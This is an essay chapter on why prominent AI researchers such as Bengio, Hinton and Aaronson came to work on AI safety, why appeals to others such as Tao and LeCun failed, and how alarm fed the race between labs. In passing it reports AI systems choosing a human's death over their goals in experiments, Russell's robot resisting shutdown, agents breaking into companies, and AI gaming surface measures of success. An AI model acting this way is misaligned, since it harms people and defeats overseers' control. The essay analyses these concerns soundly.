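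## Researchers who changed their minds

Without such an experiment, we can look at researchers who changed course and ask why they did. A recruiter's letter to Ines would most likely name Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, is less famous but has written more about what people urged him to do. If any of the three changed course because somebody told him he ought to, the letter about Ines's duty has a good precedent.

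Researchers didn't always change their beliefs and their actions together. Bengio accepted an argument for years without acting on it. Aaronson took a job in AI safety even though he didn't accept the usual argument for working on it.

### Yoshua Bengio

Krueger, one of Bengio's students, told Canadian parliamentarians that in 2012 he took Hinton's online course on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, and realised that it might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. Worried about extinction, he went to Montreal to study under Bengio, hoping that the experts had good reasons not to be concerned. He found that hardly anyone was thinking about the risk, and that researchers feared for their careers if they brought it up. He has raised it at every opportunity since.

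Bengio remembers it much the same way. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from the autumn of 2023, he says he supervised Krueger's master's degree and knew how concerned Krueger was, but "didn't really pay too much attention". He assumed that dangerous AI was far away and that the benefits would come first.

In 2019 Yoshua Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about keeping control of very capable machines. He writes that he understood the argument intellectually but hadn't digested what it meant for himself and his career. He thought it was good that some people studied AI safety, but he kept trying to give AI systems the ability to reason deliberately, one of the main things they lacked.

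He carried on because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and because the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from current systems, which made it hard to design safety measures in advance. So even if he had accepted that the danger was enormous, he could have said there was nothing useful he could do about it yet.

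Moral reasons evidently affected his work in those years when the harm seemed close. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, later led an international working group on responsible AI, and worked on drug discovery, climate change and discrimination by algorithms.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 was clearly better at reasoning, though he thought its makers had probably changed little except the computing power and data. He had also spent more than two years on a training method that might close the remaining gap. For these reasons, he cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

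His conduct changed within months. In March 2023 he signed an open letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. He testified before the US Senate and told TIME he intended to start moving his research towards technical safety. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that does technical safety research. The change began about a decade after he first heard of the danger and nearly four years after he read Russell's draft.

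He describes the change as painful. Most people want to think their work does good, he writes, so they push the opposite thought away or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He told TIME it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing you'd been building a bomb that would kill everyone. He also wrote that he could not rationally dismiss the catastrophic possibilities or ignore what he felt for his 20-month-old grandchild.

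In later interviews he talks more about his family. In 2024 he told Turner, in *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don’t regulate AI*, that it's difficult "to go against your own church". He said he had understood that there were bad scenarios but thought people would work something out, and that thinking about his children made him decide to act differently. In January 2026 he told Goldman, in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that people don't let themselves have thoughts that threaten their idea of who they are, and that he had done the same "until it kind of exploded in my face thinking about my children". Pomeroy and Whiting, in *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, report that he worried whether his grandchild would have a life at 21 and live in a democracy.

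The 2023 essay gives more space to the new estimate, while the interviews give more to the children. Both accounts could be true if the estimate changed what he believed and the children changed how he acted on it. But the emphasis shifted, and only the essay dates from the year he changed his mind.

The case he now makes to others relies heavily on experiments. Fortune (2025) quoted him in October as saying that AI systems forced to choose between their given goals and a human life might choose the human's death. The experiments were artificial, but he didn't have this kind of evidence in 2019.

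He also told Goldman that three years earlier he had felt "desperate", with no notion of how to fix the problem, but that his optimism had since risen "by a big margin". The reason is an idea he calls Scientist AI, a system that would make honest predictions, have no goals of its own, and act as a check on systems that do. He admits that few people who work on catastrophic risks share his confidence. He also now runs an organisation whose value depends on the idea working, and by his own account people find it hardest to question a belief when they have such a stake in it.

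### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton had long thought that computer models weren't as powerful as the human brain, according to MIT Sloan. In the spring of 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views and now expected machines to become much more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023).

Hinton's reasoning in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) starts with hardware. A digital computer keeps its software separate from the machine, which takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. A brain uses less energy because it learns to use the peculiarities of its own cells, but what it learns is useful only in that brain and is lost when the brain dies. Hinton thinks engineers could build low-power machines that learn this way, and he described an algorithm for doing it in a Cambridge lecture that May, announced in CSER's *Geoff Hinton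 Public Lecture* (2023).

A digital model can run on any suitable machine, so Hinton calls it immortal. Thousands of copies can also read different texts and then pool what they learn by exchanging the changes to their connections. People have to use language, because the connections in one person's brain would be no use in another's. Language carries about 39 bits a second, a figure Bengio cites when he explains Hinton's argument. At that speed, reading out GPT-3's 175 billion numbers, at 16 bits each, would take more than 2,000 years.

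In a later lecture abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, Hinton adds that digital machines can use backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust each connection, and that nobody has found a method for analog hardware that scales as well. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent. He thinks we probably couldn't stop such a system if it ever wanted to take control, so the most urgent research question in AI is how to make sure it never wants to.

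This argument is about what machines can do and doesn't show that they would want control. Hinton even suggests that machines should be less prone to religion and war than we are because they didn't evolve. Anyone who accepts the argument still needs another one, like Russell's about machines pursuing the wrong goals, before they have much reason to expect a disaster.

Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton reached similar conclusions "without talking to each other", which makes their agreement better evidence than if one had persuaded the other. But they were looking at the same chatbots, and Bengio later used Hinton's lecture to explain why human-level AI would soon become superhuman.

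Hinton acted soon after he changed his mind. In May 2023, aged 75, he left his post as a vice-president and engineering fellow at Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI and his regrets, according to TIME's profile of him. Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, met him ten minutes after the *New York Times* announced his departure and heard that he hadn't been able to sleep for months. He has campaigned ever since. He gave up a prestigious job, but he already had the Turing Award and a secure reputation, so he sacrificed less than Ines would by leaving a doctorate.

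Hinton now makes appeals of his own. In U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, he advises young researchers to compare the number of people making AI better with the number trying to stop it getting out of control, and asks, "Where could you make the most impact?" The appeal is gentle, and a student can check the numbers herself.

### Scott Aaronson

Aaronson had heard a strong moral appeal for about 15 years. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky had read each other's blogs since the mid-2000s, and Yudkowsky urged everyone who could to drop what they were doing and work on AI risk. In *OpenAI!*, the June 2022 post announcing his change of direction, Aaronson says he had kept his distance from the issue. Even if he agreed that the danger was huge, he asked, what did people want him to do about it today?

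Aaronson gave his reasons more fully in two later accounts. In an interview with Filan (2023), he said that even the most important problem in the world may not be ready for science. He argued that scientists need an external check, either a clear mathematical theory or data, to tell them when they are wrong. Quantum computing had the theory and machine learning had the data, but AI safety had neither for decades, and much of it struck him as a form of theology. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (Aaronson, 2022), he also said that a field without such feedback risks becoming like a cult, where the important problems are whichever ones the leaders call important.

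This responds to the premise that Ines could make the catastrophe less likely. Stressing the urgency more couldn't have answered it, since nobody had told him how his skills would help.

Some readers of Scott Aaronson's blog asked what it would take to get him to work on AI alignment. He treated it as an amusing hypothetical and said he would need a technical question that somebody could answer, even a small one, on which he had an unusual angle. He added that he had an "absolutely terrible track record" of working on things because he abstractly felt he "should". Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. After long conversations with Leike and others, Aaronson decided that he was serious.

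By then, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 let researchers test ideas about safety on real systems. Paul Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's who had left quantum computing to work on AI safety, had also brought in ideas from Aaronson's own subject, complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve and to check.

The systems also changed his mind about Ray Kurzweil's prediction that enough computing power would somehow produce intelligence. As a student he had thought it was "the stupidest thesis I've ever heard", but in 2022 he told his audience that Kurzweil had turned out to be far more right than most people expected.

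Scott Aaronson's commitment was limited at first. He took a year's leave from the University of Texas to work at OpenAI, mostly from home, and kept 30% of his time for his quantum research centre. He told one of the students who were counting on his course that they gave him more pause than anything else. He later extended the leave to two years. One of his projects was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that would let a teacher find out whether ChatGPT had written an essay.

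Aaronson sees a connection between everyday problems, such as students using chatbots for homework, and the risk of extinction. He told Filan that if researchers can't stop a chatbot from giving out instructions for bombs, they can hardly expect to align a superhuman system. Filan asked whether he'd be willing to spend a year on these problems even if they had little to do with AI killing everyone, and he said yes.

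In 2023, when Aaronson was already at OpenAI, he still didn't accept Yudkowsky's account of how AI would destroy us. *Why am I not terrified of AI?* describes friends in the Bay Area repeatedly asking him why he wasn't more frightened. In *Openness on OpenAI*, from 2024, he says that avoiding the subject for 15 years now seems "a huge mistake". When a reader asked whether his time at the company had changed his view of how important AI safety was, he said he didn't know that it had, after the "one monster update" that GPT's success had forced on him.

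### Evidence, argument and feeling

None of the three says he changed his mind because someone told him it would be wrong not to. There are three main explanations for the changes, and they fit the three men to different degrees.

The simplest explanation is that they changed their minds because of new AI systems. Bengio had heard the worry about AI from Krueger and read it in Russell's work, but he carried on with his research until ChatGPT appeared. Aaronson had heard it for even longer and moved into AI safety after GPT-3. But the systems affected different beliefs. Bengio came to think that human-level AI might come soon, and Aaronson that he could do something useful. Hinton changed his mind about whether machines would overtake brains. None of the three needed a recruiter to keep telling him that the stakes were enormous.

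Seeing systems like ChatGPT was not enough to change most researchers' minds. Nearly everyone in the field saw them, but Yann LeCun was not persuaded, and in the autumn of 2023 Bengio joked that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to extinction had risen from 0.1% to perhaps 5%. Nor was seeing them necessary, since Krueger worked out in 2012 that deep learning might be dangerous after watching lectures by Geoffrey Hinton, who did not say so himself for another decade.

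A second explanation, which fits Bengio well, is that earlier arguments had made some researchers more receptive. He told Obsolete that five or ten years earlier he'd have answered the worry with "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want". Russell's book made him doubt that, and after ChatGPT he could no longer answer that there was plenty of time. After that, he said, it was "one plus one equals two". The book may explain why he reacted differently from colleagues who saw only an impressive chatbot. But he also went back and read about safety in 2023, so he might have reached the same conclusion without it.

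If the book did prepare him, anyone measuring its effect after six months would have missed it, because he had agreed politely and changed nothing. The surveys taken after Gates's interviews and Arkose's calls could likewise have understated or overstated the long-term effects.

Bengio says he took a factual claim from Russell, that an AI system's behaviour may not match its makers' intentions. Krueger seems to have brought him a similar worry, and neither man describes it as a reproach. This supports telling scientists about the danger early, but it doesn't show that telling them their duty early does any good.

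Krueger's part is hard to measure. Bengio thanks him in the 2023 essay, along with 14 other people, and Krueger doesn't claim in his testimony to have changed his former teacher's mind. He does say that he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which both Bengio and Hinton signed. Krueger had gotten little response from Bengio for a decade, but within months of Bengio's change of mind he had a statement ready for him to sign, and this may have mattered more than another argument.

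The third explanation is that emotion turned an accepted belief into action. Bengio says that in 2019 he had the argument but not the feeling. But he had children in 2019 too, and thinking about them didn't stop him then. By 2023, his new estimate put the danger well within their lifetimes. He also had a new grandchild, born about a year before ChatGPT, so we can't tell from his account how much was due to the child and how much to the chatbot.

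The letter about Ines's niece imitates the end of Bengio's story but leaves out what came before it. Bengio's fear fitted a belief he had reached by himself, without anyone using his grandchild to persuade him. Emotion had also helped hold him back, because he avoided the painful thought that his work might be harmful. Making Ines feel guilty about her grippers might give her the same motive to find a reassuring argument.

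Hinton's fear may have come with his new belief, so his sleepless months don't show that fear made him resign. Aaronson, who didn't have that fear, moved to AI safety because he had found an interesting problem and thought worrying about AI had become prudent. He also said he was looking forward to a break from teaching.

Moral reasons did matter to Bengio and Aaronson once they believed the facts. Bengio told Turner that he feels a duty to speak because his scientific reputation gives his voice some impact. Hardly any scientist needs convincing that human extinction would be bad, but the two men had lacked a reason to think that it was close enough to worry about, or that they could do something about it.

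A better case for the earnest advocates is that, by continuing to talk about extinction when it was embarrassing, they may have made it easier for respected scientists to join later. Krueger describes a field in which the subject was taboo, and Aaronson admits he stayed away until he could point to GPT-3 to justify himself to critics. But the advocates may also have made joining harder. Part of what kept Aaronson away was that the field looked like theology to him, and he would presumably have come sooner if they had offered him a theorem to prove.

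### Stories that people tell about themselves

All three accounts come from the people concerned, and scientists would rather say that evidence persuaded them than that fashion did. Aaronson defends his delay by saying he can think of almost no research programme that succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science. If he had accepted the worry earlier, he might have had to accept many dubious ones too. He compares himself to the many physicists of the 1930s who took nuclear chain reactions seriously only when the idea was about to become mainstream (Szilard, whom Bengio cites, took out his patent years before). He concedes that this defence may be self-serving.

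Bengio's accounts don't entirely agree either. In University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, he recalls that in the early years of the field "only a few nuts like me" were telling people to be careful. In the 2023 essay he says that for most of his career he didn't think about how people might misuse his research, and that he was wrong and short-sighted to ignore it. He may have different years or different dangers in mind. But if we can't be sure when he started worrying, we should be careful about treating one remembered moment as the cause. Interviewers also tend to ask about turning points, and people probably get better at supplying one the more often they are asked.

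The bigger problem is that these researchers all changed their minds. Other people presumably read *Human Compatible* in 2019, thought it was a good book, and are still working on faster chips, but nobody asks them about their feelings. To find out how the book affects scientists, we'd need to follow everyone who read it, including those who liked it and did nothing. The arguments competition had the same fault, because entrants collected cases where famous doubters were wrong.

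Choosing famous converts also biases the comparison between the three explanations. Somebody who changed his mind in 2023 after thirty years of building neural networks was bound to mention ChatGPT. People who entered AI safety before ChatGPT can't have been responding to it. Krueger was worried before he met Bengio, and Christiano had left quantum computing before there was anything like GPT-3 to experiment on. Both were students when they became interested, so they had less past work to disown. If we interviewed only people like them, we might decide that argument explains nearly every change of mind.

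Ines is at about the career stage Krueger had reached, but she has lived with chatbots for years, so a recruiter can't give her the shock Bengio had in the winter of 2022. Showing her newer experiments may help if she thinks the danger is remote, and giving her a problem about robots that won't stop may help if she thinks there's nothing for her to do. The recruiter can find out which she thinks by asking her what Aaronson's readers asked him.

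## Appeals that failed or backfired

An appeal can have no effect, as when Ines never answers the recruiter's letter. It can strengthen opposition, as when she answers with an essay against the whole field of AI safety. It can also produce the opposite of what the recruiter wanted, as when she becomes so worried about AI that she joins a company racing to build it.

Hardening one's opposition or doing the opposite of what was asked counts as a backfire only if the appeal caused it. Ines may have disliked the field for years before the letter came, or already had the job offer. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the letter, but it helps to know what a person thought before the appeal and whether the reasons they give relate to it.

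### The email to Terence Tao

People in AI safety have wanted for years to recruit Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In June 2022, P., a user of the forum LessWrong, posted a draft email asking Tao to work on alignment. It said that the heads of two AI organisations wanted him, that the problem was extremely important and urgent, and that if AI came as soon as one of those heads expected, it would "deeply affect you and your family". This warning resembles the letter about Ines's niece but is milder. P. gave the forum until 23 June to explain why sending the email would be a mistake.

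Several readers criticized a draft email urging the mathematician Terence Tao to work on AI safety. One found a "sort of violence or pushiness" in it, arguing that Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's judgment about what was urgent, and that people who make such claims to strangers are often trying to coerce them. The same reader thought the email would do mild harm if Tao read it, and wanted it to link to technical arguments instead. Another pointed out that cranks already fill the comments on Tao's blog with advice on how he should spend his time. A third worried about exhausting his patience, but also proposed a billboard and a $50,000 bounty for getting a reply from him. Only one reader suggested mathematical questions for Tao, a few open problems about random matrices, on which he has written a book.

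P. gave up the plan after hearing that somebody with a much better chance would soon contact Tao. Nobody reported the outcome, even when another user later asked. So we have no evidence that Tao ever received such an appeal, and we can't count his silence as a reply.

There is evidence of one conversation, which Hassabis described in DeepMind's podcast episode *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (March 2022). He said that as AI neared human level, its makers should perhaps pause and bring in the world's best minds to prove things about it. He had told Tao that this was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but admitted that he "didn't quite tell him the full plan". As Hassabis told it, this was a friendly chat about something that might happen later, and he didn't ask Tao to do anything that year.

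Tao later said, in La Nación's *Terence Tao* (November 2024), that it was theoretically possible AI would destroy humanity but that this didn't worry him much. He thought current systems were very good at riddles but terrible in unusual situations, and that by the time they could do very dangerous things, people would have 10 or 20 years' experience of defending themselves. Recruiters would say that experience with weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. This is a disagreement about the facts, so a stronger statement of the stakes wouldn't have resolved it.

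He has grown more worried since then, though not about extinction. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) argue that strict regulation now would mostly shut down the good uses of AI, such as speeding up science, without getting rid of the malicious ones. They use "existential risks" to mean risks to the livelihoods of skilled people. In this autumn's Prospect article *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’*, Tao says he isn't overly anxious about a threat to humanity's existence, but sees a serious risk that within the next year or so the internet will go out for days or the American banking system will fail.

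In October Tao made an argument closer to the recruiters' own. According to ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来*, he told an audience at his university that people may soon hand AI problems about power grids, air traffic control or new drugs without understanding the models it works with. The AI could then find a loophole and meet every surface measure of success while missing what people wanted. Safety researchers have worried about this for years. Tao seems to have come to the same worry by watching what AI was doing to mathematics, where a machine can now produce a proof that nobody understands.

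He is also capable of dropping his research for an emergency. Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* reports that he was doing very little mathematics this October because he was busy with what AI is doing to his profession and to young mathematicians, some of whom may lose years of work. Nobody needed to tell him it was urgent, since it was happening to his own students and colleagues.

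### Mathematicians who did move

Yudkowsky wrote that his institute would gladly pay Tao, but that advisers always told him you can't pay people of that calibre to work on problems that don't interest them. A reader with a mathematical background doubted this and offered some counterexamples. Abhinav Kumar helped solve the long-open sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, then left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a hedge fund. The Chinese technology company Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists.

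The same reader suggested trying Aaronson instead, because of the blog remark that Jan Leike also noticed. The forum spent its effort on the wording of a letter to someone who had shown no interest, while Leike responded to Aaronson, who had more or less said on his blog that he was interested.

Since then at least one leading mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, has moved to AI safety. He won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the prizewinners' press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. He is using the publicity to steer others into the field. He also expects AI to become far better than professional mathematicians at their current work, so he had less reason than Tao had in 2022 to think his mathematics couldn't wait.

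*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum post by an academic mathematician, gives the best account of how appeals to mathematicians now go. The mathematician tells colleagues about the danger from AI when the subject comes up and points them to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 20 of them have come to put the chance of catastrophe above 5%. The mathematician knew these people well and thinks the talks may work only because of that, since it sometimes takes some force to stop a colleague from changing to a more comfortable topic. A year earlier, colleagues only stared in disbelief. Now they do that and then ask what they should do, and the mathematician has no good answer.

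We have only the writer's own count, and AI was proving theorems throughout that year, which may be why many of them were persuaded. The post also contains a warning for recruiters, who could easily concentrate on one famous man who isn't very worried and miss dozens of less famous people who are about to change jobs anyway. Senior mathematicians are leaving for OpenAI without having thought about extinction "for five minutes", and the writer mainly hopes to talk some of them out of going, with recruiting them for alignment as a bonus.

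A commenter on another forum thread made a similar complaint. In 2023, when Tao was helping to run a workshop on AI and mathematical reasoning, *Terry Tao is hosting an AI to assist mathematical reasoning* suggested using the workshop to "nerd snipe" him, or hook him with an irresistible problem, but warned that a half-baked attempt might put him off the whole field. The commenter replied that the community proposed recruiting Tao several times a year without explaining why it would help, beyond his being famous for being very smart.

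### Yann LeCun

LeCun has heard the arguments. He has known Bengio and Hinton for decades, and has argued in public with people who believe AI is dangerous.

He gave his main reason in 2019, when he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans want power, they argued, because they evolved as social animals competing for rank, and a machine won't want it unless somebody builds that wish in. This answers the crude fear of a machine that hates us, but not the argument from instrumental convergence, which is that a machine could seek power as a means to some other goal.

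Russell put that argument to LeCun a few weeks later, in a long Facebook exchange that Bengio also joined. Russell's example was a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, and which therefore stops people from switching it off. LeCun thought that only a very foolish designer would give a robot that single goal with no constraints, and that engineers would notice such behaviour and correct it, as they do with other machines.

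LeCun has three further reasons. He thinks the language models behind today's chatbots lack the working model of the physical world that lets animals predict what their actions will do, so enlarging these models won't produce human-level intelligence. He thinks engineers will make AI safe gradually, the way they made jet engines reliable, and that it's pointless to try before anyone has designed the AI. And he thinks future systems can have their limits built in as objectives they can't override. At the end of 2025 he left Meta and started a company to build AI around models of the world, so he now has a commercial interest in being right about the first of these.

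Ines might find him more persuasive than the recruiter does. She works every day with machines that can't pick up an unfamiliar mug, the sort of failure he has in mind. His view of language models has looked weaker as they've done things in mathematics and programming that few people expected, but on physical skill she'd still trust her own experience over a chatbot's exam results.

LeCun's remarks about tone got sharper as the warnings spread. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI taking over were "preposterously ridiculous". That October he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of stirring up fear to win regulation that would shut out open competitors, and said that Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that people urgently needed to work out how to control systems much smarter than themselves, LeCun replied that we would first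 need some hint of how to design a system smarter than a house cat. He said such urgency revealed an "extremely distorted view of reality".

A moral appeal that leans on urgency gives LeCun another reason to distrust the speaker. But such appeals didn't make him an opponent, because he had the same technical objections in 2019, before most of the public had heard of the debate. He blames this summer's break-ins by AI agents on bad engineering, which is also what he said about the coffee robot. Since 2019 he seems to have added a suspicion of motives. The company heads probably did more to cause that than anything in the argument, because they signed warnings about a technology they were selling.

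If only a foolish design can produce a dangerous robot, as LeCun argues, then it matters a good deal that one of the richest AI companies in the world produced a foolish design. His point may still hold for a better kind of AI, but other people are building the kind he thinks is badly engineered.

### Objections to talk of extinction

Kyunghyun Cho of New York University worked with Bengio in Montreal on the method that greatly improved machine translation. In June 2023, just after hundreds of researchers had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, he told VentureBeat that he was disappointed by the discussion of extinction, which he said was "sucking the air out of the room". He wanted more attention to AI's current harms and benefits, and he disliked the idea of hero scientists who will save everybody.

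Complaints like his rest on a serious point about arithmetic. Treating extinction as an unlimited loss leads back to Pascal's mugging, because any chance of it, however small, then outweighs problems like biased hiring software and fake news. A recruiter who multiplies a finite number of lives by an admitted guess at the probability might still find that other work matters more. Saying that nothing else matters if we're all dead rules out that result, and a colleague who has spent ten years on biased hiring software will notice.

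Other critics object to how the argument works. After the Anthropic resignation described below, CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, a professor's commentary, objected to an "annoying catch-22" in which nobody can say how a superintelligence would kill us, because we'd have to be superintelligent to know. The professor added that being clever doesn't give a machine power, joking that turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission. People worried about AI will find that joke too comfortable, since agents that break into other companies do so without permission. But the professor takes engineered viruses more seriously, noting that Stanford researchers had just used an AI model to design 16 new ones, which a mail-order laboratory made. A recruiter talking to this critic would do well to start with engineered viruses.

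The computer scientist Cal Newport reacted to the same news with anger. Staff at Anthropic had said in public that AI might kill everybody, and Newport took this as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He had already heard about an engineer in 2023 who was certain that runaway AI was months away, so he was probably hard to persuade. But we can be fairly sure the staff's words caused his reaction, because he quotes them. A warning about a danger sounds different when it comes from people who are helping to create that danger, whatever they meant by it.

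### Alarm as a reason to build

Some appeals backfired even though the listener believed them. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran a firm that invests in start-ups, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

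Yudkowsky had done the most to spread alarm about AGI, but in February 2023 Altman posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said he had got many people in the field interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Yudkowsky did not want the credit, because he thinks that whoever builds AGI will kill everybody.

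Altman's tweet is genuine, but it is also a joke at a critic's expense, so its claims need checking. The claim about DeepMind has some support. Its founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first big investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran in 2010. The claim about OpenAI fits Altman's 2015 email, which is better evidence than the tweet because he wrote it before he had anything to explain away. But he was writing to Musk, who was known to fear AI, and someone looking for a rich partner tends to mention what that partner cares about.

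Even if alarm was decisive for Altman, AI might not have come much later without it. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Alarm probably had more influence on who built AI, and what they told themselves about it, than on whether it was built.

Anthropic was founded partly in response to OpenAI, just as OpenAI was founded in response to Google. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and started their own company. They reasoned that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it's better to have people who care about safety at the front than to leave that place to others. A commenter on the mathematicians' thread blamed Musk's alarm for about a quarter of what goes on at the leading companies and cited the politician's syllogism: something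 must be done, this is something, so we must do this.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had spent three years working on how to train AI models. According to Financial Express (2026), he left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier this year because he believed in its efforts to make models safe. So concern about AI had led him to a job making AI more capable. He resigned on 8 September, after about four months, and said he was leaving the industry.

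Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes the researcher's view that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Those at Anthropic had, he thought, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's chat channel. He wrote that anyone trying to solve alignment at top speed should first be extraordinarily confident that there's no better way.

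The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that the researcher thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure around it, but didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

Many people suspect that such warnings are advertising. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Coxon denied his was a marketing stunt and wrote that executives who choose sensible words for the press had expressed fear to him in private. We have only his word for those conversations. The timing of his departure is better evidence that he was sincere, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he no longer had anything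 to gain from raising the company's value. Anthropic was reportedly about to go public at close to $2 trillion, so leaving then probably cost him a lot of money.

Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in a public reply to Coxon, writing that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. In a follow-up, he explained that his worry is superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

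His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that senior staff worry more than junior staff do. He thinks commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors explain why the companies carry on regardless.

This is unusual in the history of appeals to scientists. Recruiters generally assume that experts would act differently if they really understood the stakes. If Coxon is right, the company where people understand the stakes best is racing as hard as the company where they don't. Hubinger and Coxon disagree very little about the danger, yet one stayed and the other left the industry, so something other than the size of the risk must explain their different choices.

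### If others will build it anyway

Many thoughtful people accept the builders' argument. A commentary published by NDTV after the resignation groups their reasons into three: the benefits may be worth the risk, nobody can learn from a distance how to make dangerous AI safe, and if you stop, someone less careful will get there first.

Some evidence supports the point about distance. Anthropic's staff can examine its most capable models before anyone else, and the company produced some of the best-known experiments in which AI systems misbehave, including the kind Bengio now cites. Its staff can also tell the public what insiders think, as Hubinger and Marks did.

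Suppose there's a 20% chance of catastrophe if a careless company wins the AI race and a 10% chance if a careful one does. A careful company that enters with an even chance of winning lowers the overall risk from 20% to 15%. If those were the only effects, its founders would be right to enter, and a scientist who refused to help them on principle would be making things worse.

But the new company also gives the others a reason to hurry. If haste makes both chances a third higher, the overall risk is 20% again. The company may also prevent an agreement. Suppose that without it, there was a one in four chance that the remaining companies would all agree to stop. The risk would then have been 15% without a careful company in the race, the same as with one and no agreement. Either effect is enough to cancel the benefit, and the founders can't easily measure either one.

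Events since 2015 suggest that haste, at least, is real. OpenAI began as a way to keep Google from developing advanced AI first. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" and rushed out competing products. That doesn't prove that the world would be safer without OpenAI, since Google might have moved just as fast a few years later, without public scrutiny. But in his email Altman treated the speed of the race as outside his control, and he turned out to be one of the people who set it.

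The premise that others will build it anyway is also partly self-fulfilling. If each company continues only because it expects the rest to, each can truthfully cite the others as its reason, even though all of them might prefer to stop. In Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'*, from November, Alexandr Wang of Meta calls it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its safety is in question. He runs one of the competing laboratories, so it's fair to ask why he works there, but he almost certainly understands the builders' argument.

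Someone who joins a careful company because of the race should be able to say what would make them leave. They could leave, for example, if evidence showed that the company speeds up its rivals more than it restrains them, or if the company turned down a serious offer of a mutual pause. Coxon seems to have reached the point of leaving after four months. Hubinger evidently hasn't, and he may have good reasons that are too long to explain in a post on X.

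### What separates these cases

Tao heard too little for his case to count as a failed appeal. He talked with Hassabis about some future emergency, and perhaps received a letter that nobody has described. He also has emergencies of his own, in the power grid and in his students' careers. Pressing him harder would have made the sender look more like the cranks on his blog. He might now be interested in questions about AI systems that satisfy a measure without achieving its purpose, since he has started asking them himself.

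LeCun has heard many moral appeals and disagrees about the facts. He thinks the kind of machine people fear is far away and that competent engineers won't build it. A recruiter can show him a system that misbehaves even though competent engineers built it, or ask what result would worry him, but more urgent appeals only support his belief that the recruiter has lost touch with reality.

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic agreed about the danger but disagreed about what other people would do. Appeals to urgency are most dangerous with people like them, because urgency is one of their own premises. If only three years are left and a careless rival is ahead, that is an excellent reason to work nights for the careful company. A recruiter who makes the deadline sound closer without saying what the listener should and shouldn't do about it also strengthens the argument for racing.

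Ines could easily make the same mistake. She believes that a machine can't kill everybody without endangering itself while robots are too clumsy to repair power stations. If the recruiter frightens her without saying what would help, she might conclude that somebody is going to build robots with capable hands sooner or later, that it had better be somebody responsible, and that she's the obvious person. She'd then spend three years building those robots, which would remove the one obstacle to human extinction she was sure of.
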